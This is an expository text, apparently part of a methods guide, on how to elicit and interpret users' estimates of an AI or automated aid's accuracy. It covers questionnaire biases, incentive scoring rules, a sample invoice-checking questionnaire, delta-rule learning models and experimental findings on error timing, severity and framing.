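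A *halo effect* occurs when a general impression spreads to unrelated qualities. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students an interview with a lecturer who had a foreign accent and who acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version liked his accent and appearance, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Users could similarly rate a chatbot as more accurate because it is fluent or friendly. Evidence from the recent questionnaires is mixed. Ratings on the value alignment scale correlated with trust at 0.73, which may reflect a shared general impression or a real connection between the two. Kopka and colleagues found correlations below 0.25 between trust in the health advice and how absorbed people felt while reading. Researchers can limit the halo effect by defining "correct" and asking for the count of correct answers before any question about liking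 or ease of use.

One weakness of numeric questions is *anchoring*, where an arbitrary starting number pulls estimates towards it. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1974 by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants, who then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A slider that starts at 50 also supplies a starting number, and it lets people submit an answer without moving it. An empty box for a typed number avoids both problems. If the software requires a slider, its marker should stay hidden until the user clicks.

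Many people also round to 50 or 100. Someone who writes 50% may believe that half the outputs were wrong or may have no idea, and someone who writes 100% may only have noticed no errors. Hutchinson and colleagues started their slider at 50. Researchers who later reanalysed the answers excluded 20 of the 260 students for giving long runs of 0, 50 or 100 or for submitting the starting value more than half the time. Researchers can offer "I have no basis for an estimate" as a separate answer and ask for a count out of the actual number of cases, such as 30. They should also report how many users gave exactly half or the maximum, because an average hides these clusters.

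### Paying for accurate estimates

Participants have little reason to think hard about an estimate if nothing depends on it. In a study by He and colleagues, participants earned five pence for each correct decision about a review but nothing for a good estimate of the AI's accuracy. A bonus for good estimates can also counter politeness and the wish to please, because participants who inflate their estimates earn less.

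A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns an estimate and an outcome into a payment. An obvious rule for the next-output question would reward users for exaggerating. It would start from £1 and subtract 1p for each percentage point between the estimate and the outcome, counting a correct output as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. A user who believes the output has an 80% chance of being correct, and says so, would earn 80p if it is correct and 20p if it is wrong, or 68p on average. By answering 100%, the same user would earn £1 or nothing, or 80p on average.

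Squaring the gap solves this, because no answer then pays more on average than the honest one, whatever the user believes. Suppose a user believes the output is 80% likely to be correct and says so. The gap is 0.2 if the output is correct and 0.8 if it is wrong. The squares are 0.04 and 0.64, so the user earns 96p or 36p, and expects 84p on average. Answering 100% or 60% would lower that average to 80p.

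Users may not see this, however. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a refined version of the squared rule, in which the estimate determines the chance of winning a prize. Participants already knew the correct probability on some questions, so the researchers could recognise false answers. Participants given full details of the payment gave more false answers than those who were not, and tended to shift them towards 50%, as they tried to work out how to benefit from the rule.

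When participants estimate a count of past outputs, researchers can avoid the formula and pay, for example, £1 to anyone within two of the correct number. They should announce the bonus after the task, because people who know about it beforehand may start counting errors, which ordinary users don't do. Payment can also change how people do the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more for a correct maze solution.

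### A recommended set of items

The items below are for an invented study in which each user has processed 30 invoices with an AI assistant that flagged 10 as containing a mistake and passed the other 20. The last two sentences of the introduction should appear only if they are true.

*Introduction.* "These questions are about the 30 invoices you have just processed. The assistant was correct if it flagged an invoice that contained a mistake, or passed an invoice that contained none. We did not develop the assistant. Its developers will not see your individual answers."

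1. "For how many of the 30 invoices do you think the assistant was correct? Please include those you are unsure about." (A box for a number, and the option "I have no basis for an estimate".)
2. "The assistant flagged 10 invoices. How many of these do you think really contained a mistake?"
3. "The assistant passed 20 invoices. How many of these do you think really contained no mistake?"
4. "For how many of the 30 invoices did you find out for certain whether the assistant was correct?"
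5. "If you had checked the same 30 invoices without the assistant, how many do you think you would have judged correctly?"
6. "Suppose you had to check 30 more invoices like these. Considering both the time you would spend and the mistakes you would miss, how would the work go?" (Much better with the assistant; somewhat better with it; about the same; somewhat better without it; much better without it.)
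7. "What did you mainly base your answer to question 1 on?" (Open answer.)

Items 1, 2 and 3 yield signed errors for all outputs, alarms and silences respectively. The answers to items 2 and 3 should add up to roughly the answer to item 1, and a large discrepancy suggests that the user was careless or confused. Item 4 helps to separate poor judgement from missing information. Items 5 and 6 cover perceived utility, and a question on mode preference can follow them.

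If the study also needs a measure of trust, the three items from McGrath and colleagues can come last, each on its own line with a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"):

- "I am confident in the assistant."
- "The assistant is reliable."
- "I can trust the assistant."

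## When to ask, and how users form an estimate from experience

Users might answer the invoice questions differently halfway through the session than at the end, because people revise their estimates as they work. Many also give extra weight to their latest experiences, which psychologists call the *recency effect*. Two users who saw the same number of errors can give different estimates just because one saw them near the end.

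### Before, during and after the task

A question before the task records what users expect. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, researchers asked people three times how much they trusted a display that lets an automated vehicle signal to pedestrians. The average rating was 4.75 before use, 5.32 after the display had worked properly and 4.04 after it had also malfunctioned. If the researchers had asked only at the end, they could not have told whether trust had fallen or had been low from the start.

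Users who give an estimate before the task may watch for errors more closely than usual, and someone who has written "95%" may be reluctant to write "60%" an hour later. Researchers can check for these effects by asking only a random half of the users beforehand and comparing the two halves' final answers.

Asking after every case shows how much a single error changes an estimate. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people used AI answers in three kinds of task, with ten cases of each. After every case, they learned whether the AI had been correct and rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected it to be correct in future. Before each task, they had predicted what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer, so researchers can compare the predicted change with the actual one. But asking after every case interrupts the work, makes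 judging the system part of the job and is informative only if users learn each outcome.

Asking between blocks of cases is a compromise. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people estimate a face detector's accuracy after each of three rounds of 30 images. The detector improved from 70% to 80% to 90% for one group, declined in the same steps for another, and stayed at 80% for a third. When asked at the end how the detector had changed, the three groups gave clearly different answers, in the right order, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

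Trust ratings may not reflect such changes even when researchers collect them repeatedly. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an aid became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 between blocks, but the ratings did not differ between the groups or change over time. Researchers who want to know whether users noticed a change should ask about accuracy directly.

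Asking a single question at the end takes the least effort and cannot disturb the work before it. But the answer is one number for the whole session, so the researcher can't see which cases influenced it most. A reasonable plan for most studies is to ask once before the task, once after each block of 20 to 40 cases and once at the end about the whole set. Asking after every case is worth the disruption mainly in studies of how users learn.

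### Estimates after every ship

The ship classification experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues show in detail how estimates change. After accepting or rejecting each piece of advice and learning the right answer, students predicted whether the next piece of advice would be correct.

The first experiment had 120 ships. For the first 40, the advice was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. It was then right 75% of the time for both, and nobody told the students about the change. On average, their estimates started too low, moved towards the true rate and lagged behind when it changed. The estimates also dropped each time the advice was wrong. Two further experiments used larger and more frequent changes, such as alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. The estimates again followed the true rate without fully catching up.

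Giving extra weight to recent cases is sensible when a system's reliability may be changing, as it was for most of these students. But the students also lowered their estimates after errors that were not evidence of a change. Hutchinson and colleagues had fixed the number of errors in each short run of eight or ten ships, so an error made the next piece of advice slightly more likely to be right.

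### The delta rule

A simple formula called the *delta rule* describes this kind of learning:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far each case moves the estimate. Suppose two users both start with an estimate of 0.80 and have a rate of 0.2. If the first output is wrong, the estimate falls to 0.80 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.80) = 0.64. If it is correct, the estimate rises to 0.84. Both users see eight correct outputs and two errors, but one sees the errors first and the other sees them last.

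| Cases seen | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors, then eight successes | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Eight successes, then two errors | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The system was right 80% of the time for both users, but the one who saw the two errors at the start ends 12 points too high, and the one who saw them at the end finishes 18 points too low. The latest case has a weight of 20%, and each earlier case has 80% of the weight of the case after it, so the second-latest has 16%. Two errors at the end therefore lower the final estimate by 36 points, compared with 6 points for two at the start. If the errors had been the third and eighth cases, the user's final estimate would have been 0.81.

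The delta rule also predicts that an error lowers a user's estimate of the system more when that estimate is high. With a rate of 0.2, an error lowers an estimate of 0.90 by 18 points and an estimate of 0.30 by 6. Lee and Moray saw a similar pattern in one of their studies of factory automation, where failures after a reliable period reduced trust much more than failures that followed other failures. However, trust began to rise again during a long run of failures. The delta rule cannot produce this rise, because it lowers the estimate after every failure.

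In 2024, researchers tested the delta rule and several alternatives on the answers of 240 of the ship classification students. A *two-kernel* delta rule did best overall. In this rule, a person keeps two running estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart.

For example, suppose both estimates are 0.90, the slow and fast learning rates are 0.05 and 0.5, and the person reports the fast estimate only when the gap between the two exceeds 0.30. After one error, the slow estimate is 0.86 and the fast one is 0.45, so the person reports 0.45. If the next output is correct, the fast estimate rises to 0.73 and the gap is 0.14, so the person reports the slow estimate of 0.86. A single error causes a steep but brief drop in the reported estimate. The ordinary delta rule did not easily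 fit both the strong reaction to the latest case and the slow learning over many cases.

The two-kernel version scored best in seven of the eight conditions, on a measure that rewards close fit and penalises complexity. A model that bases each answer on a single remembered case scored best in the eighth, mainly because of one student with unusual answers.

Among the students whose answers clearly favoured one model, a simple Bayesian model best described no more than 9% in any condition. This model assumes that the system's reliability is fixed and counts every case equally, which is sensible if the system doesn't change. A user who starts with the equivalent of eight successes and two errors, then sees eight more successes and two more errors, ends at 16 out of 20, or 80%, whatever the order of the new cases.

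Students differed widely. Depending on the condition, the two delta rules together best described 26% to 61% of the students with a clear result. A model in which people hold an estimate until enough evidence builds up against it, then jump to a new one, best described 9% to 37%. A model with no learning best described 7% to 47%, perhaps because some of those students were not trying. An average curve can therefore show a pattern that few users followed, so researchers who collect repeated estimates should also plot each user separately.

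People may also learn at different rates from errors and from successes. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fits a model to data from people working with an AI that displayed its confidence. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate for users' baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. With these rates in the delta rule above, a user's estimate for a system that is right 80% of the time would settle at about 72% on average, however many cases they saw. This gap does not hold generally, since the two rates were closer in two of the study's other conditions.

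### Early, late and severe errors

The delta rule predicts lower final estimates when errors come late, but experiments only partly support this. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, had 60 younger and 60 older adults operate a simulated farm vehicle for an hour with a system that warned of deer. The system was right in 229 of 240 short periods, or about 95%. Depending on the condition, its errors came throughout the hour, only in the first half, or only in the second half. Older participants gave lower reliability estimates when the errors came in the second half, but the timing did not affect younger participants' estimates. Trust was lower overall when the errors came late.

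Recency is one explanation. Sanchez also considers that half an hour of perfect performance may have raised people's expectations and made the later errors more of a shock.

An error's severity can matter as much as its timing. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, along with a simulated classifier's classification of every image. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Most saw the classifier wrongly flag something harmless once, while a control group saw no errors. The error came first, last or in between, and a separate group of people had judged it severe or mild.

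Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a mild one did. In direct comparisons, only the military conditions differed significantly. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." When Freel and colleagues left out the control group, severity and timing each still had an effect, but the evidence that a late, severe error was especially damaging weakened.

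These are trust ratings, not accuracy estimates. For everyone who saw an error, the classifier was right 13 times out of 14. A person could know this and still reasonably refuse to rely on a system that can make a severe mistake.

The largest study of error order, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), found that order did not affect people's impressions. It included two experiments with 713 people in total. In the first, participants checked boxes that a simulated model had drawn around faces in 40 blurred images. The model was right 60% of the time overall, but for one group it improved from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, and for another it declined from 80% to 40%. Someone following the delta rule with a rate of 0.2 would have ended with an estimate near 80% in the first group and near 40% in the second. Yet the groups'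 ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ. Order had a small effect on how closely participants' own boxes matched the model's.

The type of question may explain some of the conflict. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for a forecast right after revealing each outcome, which prompts people to think about the latest case. Pesenti and colleagues asked for an overall impression, and their participants had to judge for themselves whether each box was right. Pesenti and colleagues also used agreement scales, which may be too coarse to show a modest difference.

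*How Can I Trust You?* also reports that trust fell by 31% on average after an early automation failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant. This result is compatible with a recency effect because it compares ratings from just before and just after the failure. Recency concerns how much of the drop remains at the end of the session, and an early failure leaves more time for trust to recover.

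Late errors sometimes affect users' estimates, so researchers should show each user the cases in a different random order and record where the errors fell. They can then check whether users who saw errors in the last few cases gave lower estimates. A fixed order could make one version of a system look worse only because its errors came last. Freel and colleagues also warn that a designer could exploit the effect by arranging the cases to end on a success.

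### Noticing a gradual decline

A system can become less reliable without announcement, for example after an update or when the incoming cases change. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data from 60 people who monitored an aid and reported when they thought it was failing. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0%, 5% or 10%. People were more likely to report a failure when the loss was larger and when they had watched for longer. At 80 and 100 cases, the loss needed for half of them to report a failure was larger if the aid had started at 90% than if it had started at 75%.

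Small declines are hard to detect. If an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 15 in 100 cases, but only from two to three in 20, which could easily be chance. A fall from 75% to 70% also adds five errors per hundred, but chance variation is greater at 75%, so the decline should be harder to notice there. The participants showed the opposite pattern. They may have been less alert with the better aid, or they may have noticed the decline and thought 85% was still good enough. A report of "failure" depends on both what a person has noticed and the standard they apply, and asking for a percentage after each block would separate the two.

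User estimates are therefore a poor substitute for monitoring a system's accuracy. A stable estimate over several weeks is weak evidence that the system's accuracy has been stable.

### What users hear before they start

Users' starting estimates often come from something a developer or manager has told them. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four. They told different groups that an automated system was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, when it was actually 75% reliable. At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, those told 90% gave estimates no different from the true figure. Those told 60% underestimated the system's reliability throughout both experiments.

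The delta rule doesn't explain this difference, since under that rule experience should correct an estimate that starts 15 points too low about as fast as one that starts 15 points too high. People may tend to underestimate decision aids, in which case an inflated introduction would offset that tendency and a pessimistic one would add to it. The 90% group's estimates would then be accurate only because two errors cancelled out. That would be a bad reason to exaggerate a system's reliability, particularly as the introductions made little difference to how people used it.

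The wording of a true statement could matter too. "Right in 75 cases out of 100" and "wrong in 25 cases out of 100" contain the same information but draw attention to different outcomes, which psychologists call *framing*. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) varied both the description of an automated driving system (positive or negative) and its reliability (50%, 75% or 100%). Its main findings concern the type of error and reliability itself, which increased trust but reduced people's awareness of the driving situation. These findings don't show which wording is better, but a study should use the same wording for all its users.

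Being told how reliable a system is may affect users differently from learning it through use. Chen, Xiong and colleagues, in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, point out that most research lets participants learn a system's reliability by using it, whereas real users may just be told a number. Studies of decision-making have found that people choose differently in these two situations. Chen and colleagues designed an experiment to test for the same difference with warnings about phishing, in which fraudulent messages or websites try to steal information.

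When users get both a description of an AI system and experience with it, the description may affect only some of their estimates. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), one group received information about an AI's accuracy and another did not, and both then used its recommendations. Afterwards, their average estimates of its overall accuracy were almost the same, at 68.2% and 67.0%. For cases in which the AI had answered "over 21", however, the informed group's average estimate was 70.9% and the uninformed group's was 65.1%, compared with a true figure of 73.3%. Individual answers were off by an average of 14 points in the informed group and 21 points in the other. Asking only about overall accuracy would have missed the effect of the information.

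Researchers should therefore report exactly what participants were told about the system, including any figure for its reliability in a tutorial or consent form. If the aim is to find out what users learn from experience, the introduction should contain no such figure and no phrase that suggests one, such as "very reliable".

### Asking users to correct the system

Many AI systems ask users to correct mistakes in their output, either to improve the result or to train the system. In the 2020 face detection experiment, participants in half the conditions had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, while the others only marked each image as right or wrong. Those who made corrections gave significantly lower accuracy estimates and trusted the detector less, even when it improved from round to round.

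Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the extra effort made the errors more memorable. But the participants who made corrections had also heard that the system would learn from them, so they may have been disappointed with its progress. To separate these two possible causes, the 2026 follow-up had some participants make corrections and others only mark images, and told half of each group that the system was updating. The system actually stayed at 80% throughout. Telling participants that it was updating made no significant difference to their estimates or their trust.

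The evidence on corrections themselves became weaker. Honeycutt and colleagues write in the abstract that corrections lowered perceived accuracy, but in the results they report a p-value of .050 and treat the difference as not significant. A p-value of .050 means that, if corrections had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about one study in 20. This is right at the usual cut-off, so the result is best described as uncertain. The follow-up was also not an independent test, because two of its four groups came from the 2020 study.

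Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants changed the system's list of the words that best identified the subject, but this had no clear effect on their accuracy estimates. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels less like repairing a mistake. That is plausible, but the text experiments also used a different system and fewer cases per round.

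Users' estimates changed over time in all three experiments, even though the system was always 80% accurate. From the first round to the third, they fell with the images and rose with the texts. The rise also appeared when the researchers varied the order of the passages, so it was not due to one particular order. A change in users' estimates is therefore not enough to show that a system has changed.

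When comparing two systems, it is safest to have both groups of users do the same kind of checking and correcting before they give an estimate. Otherwise, a lower estimate for one system might only mean that its users had to make more corrections by hand.

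## How accuracy estimates err when users see the system's mistakes

Users can recognise a system's errors if they learn the right answers or can work them out. They then have most of what they need to estimate its reliability, yet many underestimate it. This is surprising because people often start out expecting too much of a machine.

### What people expect before they start

The soldier-detection experiments behind the 2001 framework provide the clearest figures on expectations. Students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, each for three quarters of a second. About half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. Before starting, some students heard that they would see the decisions of an automated "contrast detector", and others heard that they would see those of the previous participant. Both groups also heard that their aid was not perfect.

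Dzindolet and colleagues then asked the students how many errors the aid would make in the next 200 slides. On average, the students predicted 14 errors for the machine (93% accuracy) and 46.17 for the person (about 77%). Random guessing would produce about 100 errors. The students apparently realised that the slides would be hard for a person, but didn't expect them to be very hard for the machine.

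Such high expectations are common but not universal. Dzindolet and colleagues cite research from 1973 in which people had negative expectations of automation, and the students in the ship classification experiments began with estimates that were too low.

### The perfect automation schema

The *perfect automation schema* is one proposed explanation for why people who expect so much of a machine end up underestimating it. People with this schema believe that machines work either perfectly or not at all. They expect a human adviser to slip now and then, so one mistake barely changes their opinion of the adviser. A machine's error contradicts what they believed, so they notice it, remember it and conclude that the machine is broken or badly made. Their trust then falls much further than a single error would justify.

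*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three more studies with the Fort Sill slides that fit this account. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify them.

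Users might be told, for example, that a contrast detector can mistake shadows for a soldier. This explanation makes an error easier to understand, but it doesn't show whether the detector will make 5 or 50 errors in 200 cases. It can therefore correct excessive distrust of a good aid, but also create excessive trust in a bad one. Knowing which cases the detector is likely to get wrong would help users more, because they could check those and accept the rest.

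Other experiments support only part of the schema. In 2015, Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire that measured high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none thinking about it. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after an aid's errors, but people with high expectations did not. In a baggage-screening experiment, 225 people searched 200 X-ray images for weapons with an automated aid. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly to both improvements and declines in its reliability, which looks more like close attention than the breakdown of a schema. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed about the cause of the errors.

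The cause of an error may matter because it affects how strongly the error predicts future ones. A forecast that fails because the weather is unpredictable is weak evidence of a bad forecasting program, while a failure caused by a programming fault suggests more failures to come. *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments built around this distinction. Participants decided whether a school should close because of expected snow. The automation's errors came from the difficulty of predicting the weather in one experiment (208 people) and from its algorithm in the other (163 people). Researchers comparing two systems should at least make sure that users hear equally favorable explanations for both systems' errors.

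### Estimates after use

Most of these findings concern trust, which can fall without people misjudging how often the system is right. Studies that ask for a numerical estimate can measure both *sensitivity*, which is how much estimates rise when measured reliability rises, and *calibration*, which is how close estimates are to the measured figures. Users who rate a 60% system at 45% and an 80% system at 65% are fully sensitive to the difference but poorly calibrated, with a signed error of −15 points both times.

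Wiegmann and colleagues tested in 2001 how sensitive people's estimates are to the reliability of an automated aid that diagnosed system failures. The aid was participants' only source of information. It was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable in the first half, depending on the group, and 80% reliable for everyone in the second half. Participants' estimates responded to both the different starting levels and the later changes. People's estimates can therefore be informative about a system even when they are inaccurate.

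In the hotel review experiment, participants estimated that the AI had been right about 5.8 times in each batch of ten, but it had been right eight times. He and colleagues did not tell them which reviews in these batches were genuine, so participants had to rely on their own judgement. Even with the AI's advice, they classified only 64% of the reviews correctly.

A rough calculation suggests how this could have produced the low estimates. Participants first judged each review alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 31% of the time, and their final answers matched the AI's on 66% of reviews. If participants who agreed with the AI at first kept their answers, about half of all first answers must have matched the AI's. Someone who counted the AI as right whenever it matched their first answer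 would therefore rate it about 5 out of 10, and someone who used their final answers would rate it 6.6. The actual average lies between the two. Participants may have given low estimates because they judged the AI against their own unreliable answers, not because they were prejudiced against it.

He and colleagues also divided participants by their score on the first ten reviews. The AI had been right eight times for every participant, but the best quarter estimated 6.85 times on average, the middle half 5.84 and the worst quarter 4.69. He and colleagues suggest a connection with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate their own performance. But participants had the AI's help when they earned these scores. Those who followed its advice more often would tend to score higher and might also think better of it, so the pattern doesn't show that a lack of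 skill caused the low estimates.

The errors were much easier to see in the face detection task, where participants marked every image as right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues excluded 4 of the 111 participants for misjudging more than 25% of either the images the detector got right or those it got wrong. People who pass such a check can still misjudge some images. Suppose a user misjudges 10% of each kind. In a round with 24 correct images and 6 errors, the user would on average reject 2.4 of the correct images and accept 0.6 of the errors. The detector would then seem to have been right on 22.2 images, or 74%, instead of 80%.

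Users who misjudge correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate will tend to underestimate the accuracy of any system that is right more than half the time, because there are more correct outputs to reject by mistake than incorrect ones to accept. Researchers can check whether these misjudgements explain a low estimate by having users mark each output and comparing the final estimate with the share they marked as correct. If a user marked 74% as correct and then estimated 74%, they remembered their judgements accurately. If they estimated 65%, something other than misjudged outputs lowered the figure by nine points.

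### Errors that count for more

Errors on easy cases seem to reduce users' trust more than errors on difficult ones. In 2006, Madhavan and colleagues had people look for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed either only targets that were easy for a person to see or only difficult ones. In another, it erred either only on difficult cases or on both easy and difficult ones. People who had seen the aid fail on easy cases trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult cases, where they most needed help, and they performed worse overall.

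Their reaction would make sense with a human assistant, since someone who overlooks an obvious target will probably overlook a hidden one too. Different cases may be difficult for a machine. A contrast detector could miss a soldier standing in the open against a background of the same brightness, yet detect one behind a bush whom a person would miss. Researchers should therefore have people who aren't using the system rate the difficulty of each case, and report how many of the system's errors fell on easy ones. Two systems that are both 90% accurate could receive very different estimates if only one makes obvious mistakes.

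Easy errors are also more noticeable. *Learning From the Slips of Others* uses *salience*, or how much an error stands out, to link several findings, including the effect of easy errors and pilots' surprise at an autopilot's actions. It also describes a first-failure effect, in which the first error users encounter has a lasting influence on how they deal with the system. This would work against the recency effect and might help explain why experiments on the order of errors disagree.

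Misses and false alarms are hard to compare because they differ in salience. A false alarm interrupts the user, who looks and finds nothing, while a miss may never be discovered. If false alarms lower trust more, users may dislike them more or may just notice more of them. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both kinds of error equally salient in a simulated task in which 68 people monitored drones for collisions. Trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid tended to miss threats or to raise false alarms. Madhavan and colleagues had also found similar effects for the two kinds of error.

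Behaviour still differed in the drone task. Participants responded to alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied more on its silence when it was prone to false alarms. Both responses are sensible, because the first kind of aid rarely raises a false alarm and the second rarely misses a threat. Jackson and colleagues would have overlooked this difference if they had asked only for trust ratings. Separate questions about alarms and silences, as in the invoice questionnaire, would show whether users' beliefs follow the same pattern.

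Users may also give more weight to errors that the system states confidently. In experiments with an AI that displayed its confidence, people were especially sensitive to confidently wrong answers. In such cases, the system both gives a wrong answer and fails to warn the user that it may be wrong.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested whether violated expectations explain why wrong outputs reduce trust. They had 218 people rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. After each applicant, participants rated how well the score matched their expectations and how much they trusted the algorithm.

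Average trust was 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale when the scores were wrong. Once the researchers took into account how unexpected each score was, its accuracy made no further difference to trust. Hunsicker and colleagues conclude that violated expectations fully account for the effect. This conclusion may be too strong, because participants reported whether they had expected a score only after seeing it and rating the applicant themselves, so "unexpected" could mean "different from my own rating". The researchers also made expectations central only after registering their original plan, so the result is more exploratory than it looks.

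The same participants hardly changed their opinion of the algorithm's accuracy. Their agreement that its outputs were accurate averaged 2.72 out of 5 after the accurate scores and 2.51 after the wrong ones. Even a large error in a suitability score may not be obvious to someone reading a CV. Half the participants also saw a chart of how grades, experience and skills had contributed to each score. They stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants without a chart did, although the chart should have helped them find the errors. A different kind of explanation in the 2003 soldier studies also made people rely more on outputs they should not have relied on.

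### Rival explanations of underestimation

Users might underestimate a system's accuracy because they give its errors extra weight, or because they are cautious and report a figure somewhat below what they believe. Their estimates might also move towards the middle of the scale because they judge or remember cases imperfectly, as in the face detection example. This last effect is related to *regression toward the mean*. A study with only one version of a system often cannot distinguish these explanations.

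The table uses invented numbers to show how each process would change users' accuracy estimates for three versions of a system. In the first row, users give an error one and a half times as much weight as a success. In the second, they subtract 8 percentage points from the accuracy they believe the system has. In the third, their estimates are two thirds as far from 50% as the true accuracy.

| Process | 60% reliable | 75% reliable | 90% reliable |
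|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on errors | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| Cautious answers | 52% | 67% | 82% |
| Movement towards the middle | 57% | 67% | 77% |

All three processes give 67% for the middle version, so a researcher who tested only that version could not tell the processes apart. With three versions, the researcher can compare how far users underestimate each one. Users underestimate the worst version most if errors carry extra weight, and the best version most if estimates move towards the middle. In the second case, they would also overestimate a system that was right less than half the time. Caution is harder to separate from extra weight on errors, because the two rows differ by only a few points and real estimates vary a lot between people.

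Asking users how many outputs were wrong, instead of how many were correct, can help to identify caution, meaning a tendency to give low numbers. Cautious users will underestimate whichever number they are asked for, while users who think badly of the system will underestimate the correct outputs and overestimate the errors.

The hotel review experiment offers some evidence against caution as a general explanation. Participants also estimated how many of their own final answers were correct, on the same scale from 0 to 10. These estimates averaged 6.64 and 6.44, close to the measured 6.4, so participants were not giving low numbers for everything. The comparison isn't decisive, because an inflated view of their own ability could have offset a cautious use of the scale.

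The perfect automation schema implies that people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same error. Evidence on *trust dynamics*, the way trust changes from case to case, at first seems to support this. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a picture memory task. In each trial, they chose an answer, saw an automated recommendation and chose again. The automation's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

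Users can react more strongly to failures than to successes without being biased, though. Under the delta rule, an estimate of 80% falls four times as far after an error as it rises after a success, but these changes balance out if the system is right 80% of the time. Estimates stay too low in the long run only if the learning rate is higher for errors, as it was for the users of the overconfident AI described earlier. Even then, the same users might respond to a human adviser in the same way.

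To test whether people penalize machines more than humans for errors, a study must show them the same errors from both. In 2007, Madhavan and Wiegmann did this with advice on screening luggage, which they attributed to an expert or novice who was either a person or a machine. Participants trusted the machine more than the person overall. But when the advice was right only 70% of the time, errors made them less willing to follow the "expert" machine than the "expert" human. Another experiment found the reverse of what the schema predicts. After a teammate made an obvious error, people were less likely to agree with a human's next recommendations than with a robot's. People may therefore penalize machines more in some situations, particularly when a machine has a reputation for expertise, but the effect is too inconsistent to explain underestimation in general.

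Seeing too few cases could also leave an estimate too low, but only if the user started with a low one. A student who expects 93% and sees ten cases from a 75% system should end up too high, because ten cases are not enough to bring the estimate down to 75%. The ship classification students started too low, so limited experience plausibly explains part of their error. If it explains all of it, their estimates should approach the system's actual accuracy as they see more cases. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) used a design suited to this problem, because it measured users' sensitivity and calibration while varying both their exposure to a decision aid and the salience of its errors.

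Varying the number of cases does not by itself rule out the other processes, because more cases also mean more errors, more fatigue and more chances to forget. The face detection participants lowered their estimates from the first round to the third. If they had simply lacked evidence, their estimates would have moved closer to 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that obvious errors gradually lowered participants' opinion of the detector.

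### Where underestimation does not appear

In the textbook experiments, estimates rose from round to round instead of falling. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute this to the more subjective task, but whether a passage comes from a history book or a computer science book is as much a fact as whether an image contains a face. The text experiments also had fewer cases per round and showed users the words each classification was based on, and either difference could have contributed.

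Telling users that a system is more accurate than it is can also close the gap between their estimates and its measured accuracy. This may have happened with the participants whom Barg-Walkow and Rogers told to expect 90% accuracy from a system that was 75% accurate. An average signed error of zero therefore does not show that users judge accuracy well.

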